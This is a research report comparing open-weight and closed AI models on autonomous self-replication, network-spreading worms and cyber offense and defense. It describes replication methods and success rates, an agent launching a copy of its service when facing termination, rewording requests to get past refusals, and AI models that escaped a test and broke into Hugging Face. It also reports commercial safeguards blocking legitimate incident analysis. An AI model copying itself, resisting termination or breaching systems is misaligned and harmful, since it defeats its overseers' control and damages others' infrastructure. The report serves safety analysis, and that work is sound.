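AISI's latest public RepliBench scores appear to be from the third quarter of 2025, so they predate every open-weight model in the cyber comparisons with GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. Developers also have less reason than before to publish their own replication results. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

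### Copying weights or copying an agent program

An AI agent consists of a model and a program around it, which holds the agent's instructions and lets it use tools. Copying the model's weights produces an independent copy, but the files are large and the new machine needs suitable chips. Copying only the program is much easier. As *personality self replicators* points out, a few text files are enough to define an agent such as OpenClaw, so it can spread by copying them. Each copy still depends on a model running elsewhere.

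This dependence matters most for closed models. If all the copies call one company's paid service, someone has to keep paying, and the company can stop every copy by closing the accounts. Copies that call an open-weight model are harder to stop, because many companies may host the same model, and the copies could also use weights stored on a hijacked machine.

A closed model could end this dependence by stealing its own weights, but its developer has strong reasons to guard them. It could also try to train a replacement, which Hintze (2026) tested with a very small pretrained model in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Training a single copy took billions of tokens and days of computing, and transferred only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't yet replicate this way, for technical and economic reasons.

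Closed models have the advantage in one setting, their developer's own data center, where the weights, chips and software are in one place. A frontier model working there as a research agent would not have to find, pay for or configure anything before copying itself, although its developer could still shut the machines down. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks unauthorized copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models.

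### Open-weight models copying themselves

The first widely reported success came from *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers told each of two open-weight models to create a running copy of itself on the same computer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. Two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time, so the trials don't show which model was better at copying itself.

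The models started in a folder that held their weights and program files, on a computer with enough chips for two copies, and nothing blocked them from copying themselves. They only had to figure out how the agent was put together and get another one running. In three of its trials, Llama never worked this out.

The same group then gave 32 open-weight models the harder task of copying themselves to a second machine (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The researchers supplied the login details and the model's own files but left some necessary software off the installation list, so the model had to notice what was missing. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best, Mistral Large with 123 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, each succeeded seven times. A 14-billion-parameter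 version of Qwen2.5, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

The other 21 models may not have been completely incapable, since a model with a 26% chance of success on each trial would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

General ability is a rough guide to success at replication. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad benchmark, was 0.694, so differences in general ability account for about half of the variation in success. However, Qwen2.5 32B tied with a model almost four times its size.

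OpenAI and Google had reported that stronger closed models, including OpenAI's o1, completed only a few of the steps involved in replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies used weaker agent software. The results could also differ because OpenAI's tests included tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan models received working login details. The Fudan studies left out closed models because a copied agent would still have depended on the developer's servers. The studies therefore can't show whether open-weight models were ahead.

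Some tests give the model even more at the start, including control of the servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had 20 models manage a service on a group of servers and counted how often they started more copies of it than the job required. The updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes an agent that launched a new copy of its own service when it faced termination. Because the agents in both cases already controlled the servers, the results show whether a model would make unwanted copies when it easily could, not whether it could reach new machines.

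### Closed and open-weight models on one task

The best comparison of the two kinds of model is from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into a server and set up a copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

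| Model | Kind and release | Took control of the server | Working copy | Working copies per server taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, February 2026 | 97% | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed, March 2026 | – | 33% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight, 2026 | 58% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight, 2026 | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed, November 2025 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
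| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight, 2026 | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed, May 2025 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed, November 2025 | – | 0% | – |
| GPT-5 | Closed, August 2025 | – | 0% | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight, 2026 | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3.6-27B did better than Opus 4.5 and much worse than Opus 4.6. Since it was available by early May 2026, it lagged by less than six months, about the same as on cyber tests. It scored the same percentage as GPT-5.4, but with 48 and 36 runs, either model could really be 20 percentage points better.

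GPT-5.1's score of zero is more reliable because the model failed all 85 runs, which makes a true success rate above about 3.5% unlikely. A small open-weight model that runs on a single chip therefore did far better on this task than GPT-5.1, OpenAI's large closed model from the previous autumn.

Opus 4.6, the best closed model, succeeded 29 times and failed 7 times, while Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 16 times and failed 32 times. Opus 4.6's odds of success were therefore about eight times as high, a lead of roughly 370 points on CAISI's scale. But it had the same lead over GPT-5.4, and its odds were more than twenty times those of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, released three months earlier.

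The last column of the table shows how often models copied themselves once they had control of the server. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 57% of those cases, compared with 16% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 took control in every run, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in only 58%. If Qwen3.6-27B had taken control as often as Opus 4.6, its overall success rate would have been about 56% instead of 33%. Nearly half of its shortfall against Opus 4.6 therefore came from failing to take control more often.

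The comparison isn't entirely fair to the closed models. They couldn't copy their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them copy those of Qwen3.5-122B, which fill about 119 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own, much smaller weights and needed one chip instead of two to run them. The open-weight models also used ready-made coding agents and passed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory, while the closed models used a simpler program and had to do everything in one session. Qwen3.5-122B, which copied the same weights as the closed models, produced a working copy on 30% of the servers it controlled. That is more than Opus 4.5's 16%, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

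Counting refusals as failures changes the order, with Qwen3.6-27B succeeding in 27% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 15%. Closed models didn't consistently refuse more often than open-weight ones. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time, Opus 4.6 refused 10% and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B refused 62%. The success rates that exclude refusals are more relevant for a determined attacker, because rewording the request often got past a refusal and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to comply.

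Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could go on to copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Such chains are not yet reliable, and Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The copies took control of their targets in over 90% of runs, more often than the original had, so they were failing at the copying stage.

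All the models had important help. They knew the target's address, and the target had one easy flaw, no defenses, powerful chips and login details that the model could find after breaking in. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips and are vulnerable to current open-weight models.

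### Spreading through a network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team from Toronto and Cambridge, tested replication on a larger and more varied network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, each with common real-world weaknesses, and let it run unattended for a week. Over 15 runs, it took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network.

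The replication step was the easiest, partly because the researchers had prepared tools for it. Import AI (2026) gives success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating afterward, or 37% for a complete attack. The final reach of 62% was higher, presumably because the worm could keep trying for a week with a growing number of copies.

Many of these copies were incomplete. On machines without a suitable chip, the worm installed only the agent program, which sent its requests to a model on another infected machine. The network therefore contained both kinds of replication, and the copies without a model depended on the minority of machines that could run one. A closed model's agent program similarly depends on a paid service, but no company could switch off the worm's model.

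Guan and colleagues think that small models did badly on earlier tests mostly because they lacked technical knowledge, not because they reasoned poorly. Their agent program supplied relevant information when the model needed it. The worm used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. If they are right, a good agent program could close much of the gap between small and large models on this kind of task. No closed model took the test, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap remained.

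Anthropic's October 2026 experiments looked at even cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so small open-weight models would be about six months behind large ones.

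When GLM-5.2 had to spread to eight machines on an isolated network, it reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese report on the study. However, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 was installing a different model, with only 8 billion parameters, rather than copying itself. The closed models Palisade tested had also installed another developer's weights. An 8-billion-parameter model probably could not continue the spread on its own, given the mistakes Zhou and Freeman saw in models of up to 30 billion parameters. A strong model can evidently start a chain of replication, but the chain continues only if the models it installs are also capable enough or can still reach the strong model.

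Copies can partly make up for their weakness by sharing what they learn. 华尔街见闻 reports that when each generation of copies passed its troubleshooting notes to the next, the success rate at installing the model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. A single attempt without notes may therefore understate how well later generations of copies would do.

### Why a weaker model might spread further

The success rate of each attempt is only one of the things that determine how far a model spreads. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, and n the number of suitable machines that a copy can try before someone shuts it down. Each copy then produces on average

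R = n × p

new copies, and the population grows only if R is greater than 1. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 81% in the Palisade test, a copy would need just over 1.2 attempts on average to replace itself. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, it would need three.

A small model may well get those extra attempts, because it can run on more machines. If Qwen3.6-27B could try ten machines and a much larger model with an 81% success rate could try only one, Qwen would produce 3.3 new copies per generation and spread, while the larger model would produce 0.8 and die out. These machine counts are invented, but the models' hardware needs do differ. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Kimi K3 is far more capable, but it needs dozens of chips, and its weights are 13 times the size of the 119 gigabytes that Palisade's closed models had to copy.

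Models run slowly on cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes costing $55 each, and 华尔街见闻 reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, writing the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at a short hacking task would take 74 days. Two million such boxes, as many as one past criminal network controlled, would supply about as much computing power as 40 data-center chips. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double in number, but they think it would be hard to shut down.

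The number of attempts also depends on defenders. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade test, and Air and colleagues contrast this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. But moving 119 gigabytes and starting a large model on someone else's chips is easy to notice, and a company that watched for it could respond much faster. For this reason, Hintze expects secret copying of a current large model to be easy to detect. An agent program consisting of a few text files would attract less attention.

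Few of these tests measure how long a copy stays in operation. The Fudan and Palisade studies counted a copy as successful once it responded. Guan and colleagues let their worm run for a week, but nobody was trying to remove it. RepliBench tests persistence, but on simplified tasks. A copy in the real world would also have to survive updates, reboots and unpaid bills. Albeu reports that getting and paying for servers is still a serious obstacle.

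### Can other tests stand in for a shared replication suite?

Several studies have given open-weight and closed models the same test, but none can measure today's gap. *SOCK*, for example, scored both kinds on five tasks, but it appeared in September 2025. Hintze's test is much more recent and gave 34 models the same prompt, but it measures a different ability, writing a program that trains a tiny new model to reproduce that same program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, compared with two of seven medium-sized open-weight models and none of the 18 small ones that Hintze ran locally. The flagship group included DeepSeek's open-weight model, so the results differ more by model size than by whether the weights are open.

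| Test | Date | Why it doesn't give today's gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, RepliBench | 2025 | No published figures for open-weight models |
| *SOCK* | September 2025 | Old models |
| Air and colleagues | May 2026 | Different agent software and different weights to copy |
| Zhou and Freeman | October 2026 | Simplified, and GLM-5.2 is already near the maximum |
| Hintze | November 2026 | A different kind of replication |

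AISI's cyber ranges are a reasonable substitute for testing one part of self-replication, breaking into well-protected machines, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can then copy itself. In the Palisade test, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 both took control of nearly every server, but Opus 4 produced a working copy in 6% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 81%.

Time horizons may be a better guide to the copying stage, which mostly consists of installing software and fixing errors. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open models were up to eight months behind on METR's time horizon tasks, compared with four months on a general index. It suggested that open models might have more trouble with long tasks, or that their developers had focused on the better-known benchmarks. Neither cyber ranges nor time horizons cover identity checks, payment, access to weights or the supply of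 suitable machines, where open-weight and closed models differ most.

Replication scores predicted from these lags can also vary widely, depending on which test the lag comes from. On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 16% of its runs in the Palisade test. On AISI's short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81%. The two Opus models are only three months apart, so a small error in the estimated lag could change the prediction from a model that rarely copies itself to one that usually does.

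## What does it cost to defend with a weaker model?

How much a weaker model hurts a defender depends largely on whether the defender can try again. A company that searches its own code can run a model many times, test every flaw it reports and discard the false alarms. During an intrusion, the company has only one chance, because it can't restart the attack if the model misreads the logs or shuts down the wrong machine. A weaker model should therefore be less of a handicap for searching code than for stopping an intruder.

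### Defensive tests

Nearly all the scores compared so far measure attacks, and they are a poor guide to defensive skill. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one of the few defensive benchmarks, tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks each. In each task, the model reads published reports about an attack, searches logs from a staged version of it and writes a rule to detect it. The quality of the rule counts for 65% of the score, and the earlier steps count for 35%.

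| Model (all closed) | Released | Score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.637 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.624 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | December 2025 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | August 2025 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | November 2025 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-Mini | August 2025 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | November 2025 | 0.373 |

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were almost equal, and they tied again when Microsoft ran 25 of the tasks three times. But in Palisade's replication test, Opus 4.6 succeeded five times as often as Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-5 at writing detection rules. A company that used AI to write such rules would have lost little by staying with the older model.

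The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before acting, mattered more than the model's generation. When Microsoft raised GPT-5.1's effort from low to medium, its score rose by 0.14 points, slightly more than the remaining gap to Opus 4.6. Notes written by human experts also helped, raising GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.371 to 0.432 and closing a third of its gap to GPT-5. With the notes, GPT-5-Mini identified attack techniques twice as well but was no better at refining its searches of the logs.

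All the models scored poorly on the attacks a defender would most want help with. They averaged 0.282 on multi-step attacks in the cloud, compared with 0.585 on Linux tasks, many of which involved a single step. The benchmark uses only Microsoft's cloud and query language, and it doesn't test the response to a live intruder.

CTI-REALM's published results include no open-weight models, but Axios reported in June 2026 that the data-analysis company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run. If that result holds up, open-weight models lag less at investigating incidents than at attacking networks, where GLM-5.2 was seven months behind.

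A newer index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws, but not developing exploits. Two of its three benchmarks are private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. The index also reports separately how many tasks a model's safeguards blocked, which matters because a blocked task is as useless to a defender as a failed one. The index does not yet cover incident response, where a weaker model is probably the greatest handicap, and the older benchmark does not cover it either.

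Paying more for a model may not prevent flaws in new code. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells secure-coding training, measured the security risk in code written by more than 30 models. In its November 2026 results, where higher scores mean more risk, the budget model GPT-6 Luna scored 19.4 at $0.10 a run and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.6 at $8.17 a run. Giving models a curated set of security rules reduced risk by an average of 54% for the safer half of the models and 34% for the other half. The company has an interest in that finding because its own rules were among those it tested.

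### Prices

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, sometimes by a very large factor. The table combines prices from AISI (July 2026) with November figures from the companies Vals (reported by Mediafax) and A Security (reported by Infosecurity Magazine).

| Tester and unit of work | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19; GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85 |
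| AISI, a short task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
| Vals, an attempt at a simulated network | DeepSeek: $2–3 | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: $17–46 |
| A Security, a validated finding | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.81; GLM-5.3: $10.49 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: $9.54; GPT-5.6 Sol: $31.85 |

The largest savings come from DeepSeek's models rather than from open-weight models in general. GLM-5.2 cost over half as much as Opus 4.6 on AISI's range, and GLM-5.3 cost slightly more per finding than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Security's figures exclude the initial search for leads, browser use and reporting, so a full scan would cost more.

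A low price per finding may mean only that a model finds the easy flaws. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports November 2026 results on 100 private web targets. Hy4 Flash was the best value at $1.24 per solved target, but it solved only nine. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21.

Staff time can easily cost more than the model. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each report. The cost of each real flaw is then

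(model cost per report + $50) / precision

A cheaper model can cost more per real flaw found if it raises many false alarms, because every report has to be checked. In an invented example where each check costs $50, a model that costs $1 per report and is right 40% of the time costs about $128 per real flaw, while one that costs $10 per report and is right 80% of the time costs $75.

A stronger model can also be cheaper for difficult work because it needs fewer attempts. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, was $168, compared with $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.6 failed to complete The Last Ones, a much easier range, in ten runs, and two runs cost about as much as one GPT-6.2 Astra solve of Zero Energy.

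### How far repeated runs can make up for a weaker model

If a model has a probability p of finding a given flaw in each independent run, its chance of finding it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1, that chance is 52% in seven runs and 95% in 29. On AISI's range, one Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, which would give a 51% chance of success at p = 0.01 but no chance at p = 0.

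This arithmetic helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a model has a 10% chance of finding each one in a run. An attacker would have an 88% chance of finding at least one in a single run. A defender with the same model would find about ten in seven runs, but would need 57 runs for a 95% chance of finding all 20. At $1.19 each, those runs would still cost less than one Opus run.

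These figures are too optimistic because real runs of one model are not independent. They all use the same parameters and therefore have the same blind spots.

For example, suppose a model has a 20% chance per run of finding each of half a program's flaws and no chance of finding the others. Its average success rate is still 10%, but seven runs find only about 40% of the flaws, compared with 52% if every flaw had a 10% chance of being found per run. More runs can never find more than half. If seven runs all miss a particular flaw, the chance that the model can never find it rises from 50% to 83%. A defender should therefore change models sooner than the simple formula implies.

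BB Arena's results show the same effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 targets on its first attempt and 21 in total. If it had a 17% chance of solving each target, one more attempt at each unsolved target would have brought the total to about 31.

Using several models is one way to avoid shared blind spots. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test that the security company Echo published in November 2026. Three models each examined the same three open-source packages once. Of the 121 potential flaws they reported, 100 were each reported by a single model, and only one was reported by all three.

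| Model | Cost of three searches | Findings that passed validation | Cost per validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (restricted-access) | $303 | 25 | $12.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $30 | 8 | $3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | $22 | 9 | $2.44 |

A defender could have run GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 together for $52 and obtained up to 17 validated findings, about two thirds as many as Mythos 5.1 for a sixth of the price. But with only one run per model, the test can't show how much of the disagreement between models was due to chance. Echo validated only findings rated High or Critical, and the software's maintainers had not confirmed them.

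GPT-5.6 Sol finished its searches in 24 minutes, while GLM-5.3 took almost three hours. A company checking its code overnight could ignore that difference, but it would matter during an intrusion.

Defenders may be unable to find some flaws with any model they can use. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI tried GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted-access model, on Firefox in autumn 2026, after Mozilla had examined the browser with several generations of frontier models. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new flaws that Mozilla rated critical. The earlier models may have been unable to find some of them, or Mozilla may not have run those models often enough. The Linux results are easier to interpret because OpenAI ran GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research software. GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol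 built them for 166.

### The model in the test and the model a defender can use

Because testers usually switch off a closed model's system-level safeguards, the model may be less useful to ordinary customers than its score implies. Let b be the share of tasks on which the safeguards pass the work to a weaker fallback model. The score that a customer can expect is then

(1 − b) × tested score + b × fallback score

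On ExploitBench, Z.ai listed a score of 78% for Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and CAISI measured 38% for Opus 4.8, the fallback. GLM-5.3 scored 54%. By this formula, a customer would do better with GLM-5.3 if the safeguards diverted more than about 60% of tasks to Opus 4.8. The threshold is approximate because the scores come from different testers. It also applies only to exploit development, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

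Over a weekend in July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then asked commercial frontier models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the requests were blocked. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

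The staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware instead. With its help, they reconstructed the attack, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a cyber test. SANS, a security training organization, notes that OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced cyber refusals. The attacking models therefore had fewer restrictions than the models available to the defenders.

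The case shows that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the previous month, was good enough for one urgent defensive task. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was as good as a frontier model, because the frontier models never did the analysis. Mistakes in reading logs are also easier to correct than mistakes in blocking an intruder, since analysts can repeat the work and check the results. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It adds that the case is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

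A smaller company might not be able to run GLM-5.2 itself. SecureWorld's *Alert* lists the model at 744 billion parameters, far too large for an ordinary office computer. Renting it from a hosting company avoids buying hardware but sends the logs outside the company. The company could also use a vetted program such as OpenAI's Daybreak, though it would be better to get approval before it needs the help.

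Skilled teams have also done well with open-weight models outside emergencies. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest in the summer of 2026. Contestants searched for flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organizations. Tenzai's expertise and software presumably contributed, so the win isn't a measure of the models alone.

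### Does the lag give defenders time?

Open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, and Project Glasswing applied the idea that this lag gives defenders time to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, its participants used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models.

A study summarized in a post that Mediafax reproduces tried to measure the benefit of access by comparing 13 American companies in the program with 267 Chinese technology companies that had none. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have differed from the other companies in ways the comparison did not account for. The study also counted disclosures, and a disclosed flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix.

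Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that finding flaws cheaply favors defenders in the long run. Some flaws used to take experts months to find, which helped attackers because they could concentrate on finding just one. If a model can find all such flaws cheaply, developers can remove them first. But GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 flaws in Firefox, which shows that one round of searching is not enough, because a new frontier model can find flaws that earlier searches missed.

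Fixing flaws also creates a shorter-term danger, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users have the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an October study for Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each version came out. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 in computing to produce, and could read files from the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. None of the companies providing the model blocked the work.

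The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox research, or about $17,000 per version. They also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions needed an additional, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, so later attacks should be harder.

Even so, the result weakens the argument that the lag protects defenders. Open-weight models are further behind at finding subtle flaws than at exploiting known ones, and a published fix reveals much of what they would otherwise have to find. A defender may use a frontier model to discover a flaw that no open-weight model could have found, then expose it to those models by publishing the fix. Users are then vulnerable until they update, and the months between model releases no longer protect them.

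Anthropic had earlier found the same danger in a restricted model, Mythos Preview, which could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. If attackers had an independent 44% chance of building an exploit from each fix, a release with five serious fixes would give them at least one exploit 95% of the time.

There is little public evidence so far that criminals have used GLM-5.3 in this way. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in Spanish, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by October 6, more than a month after its weights came out. But victims often can't identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know which model was used against it when it published its disclosure.

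Defenders can shorten this period of exposure without a better model. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but even the slowest of Epoch AI's attacks took only two days. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes Mozilla's plan to stagger some fixes so that attackers can't see flaws in several layers of the browser's defenses at once. Mozilla also keeps some of its tests private until the fix has reached users, because a test can reveal what triggers the flaw.
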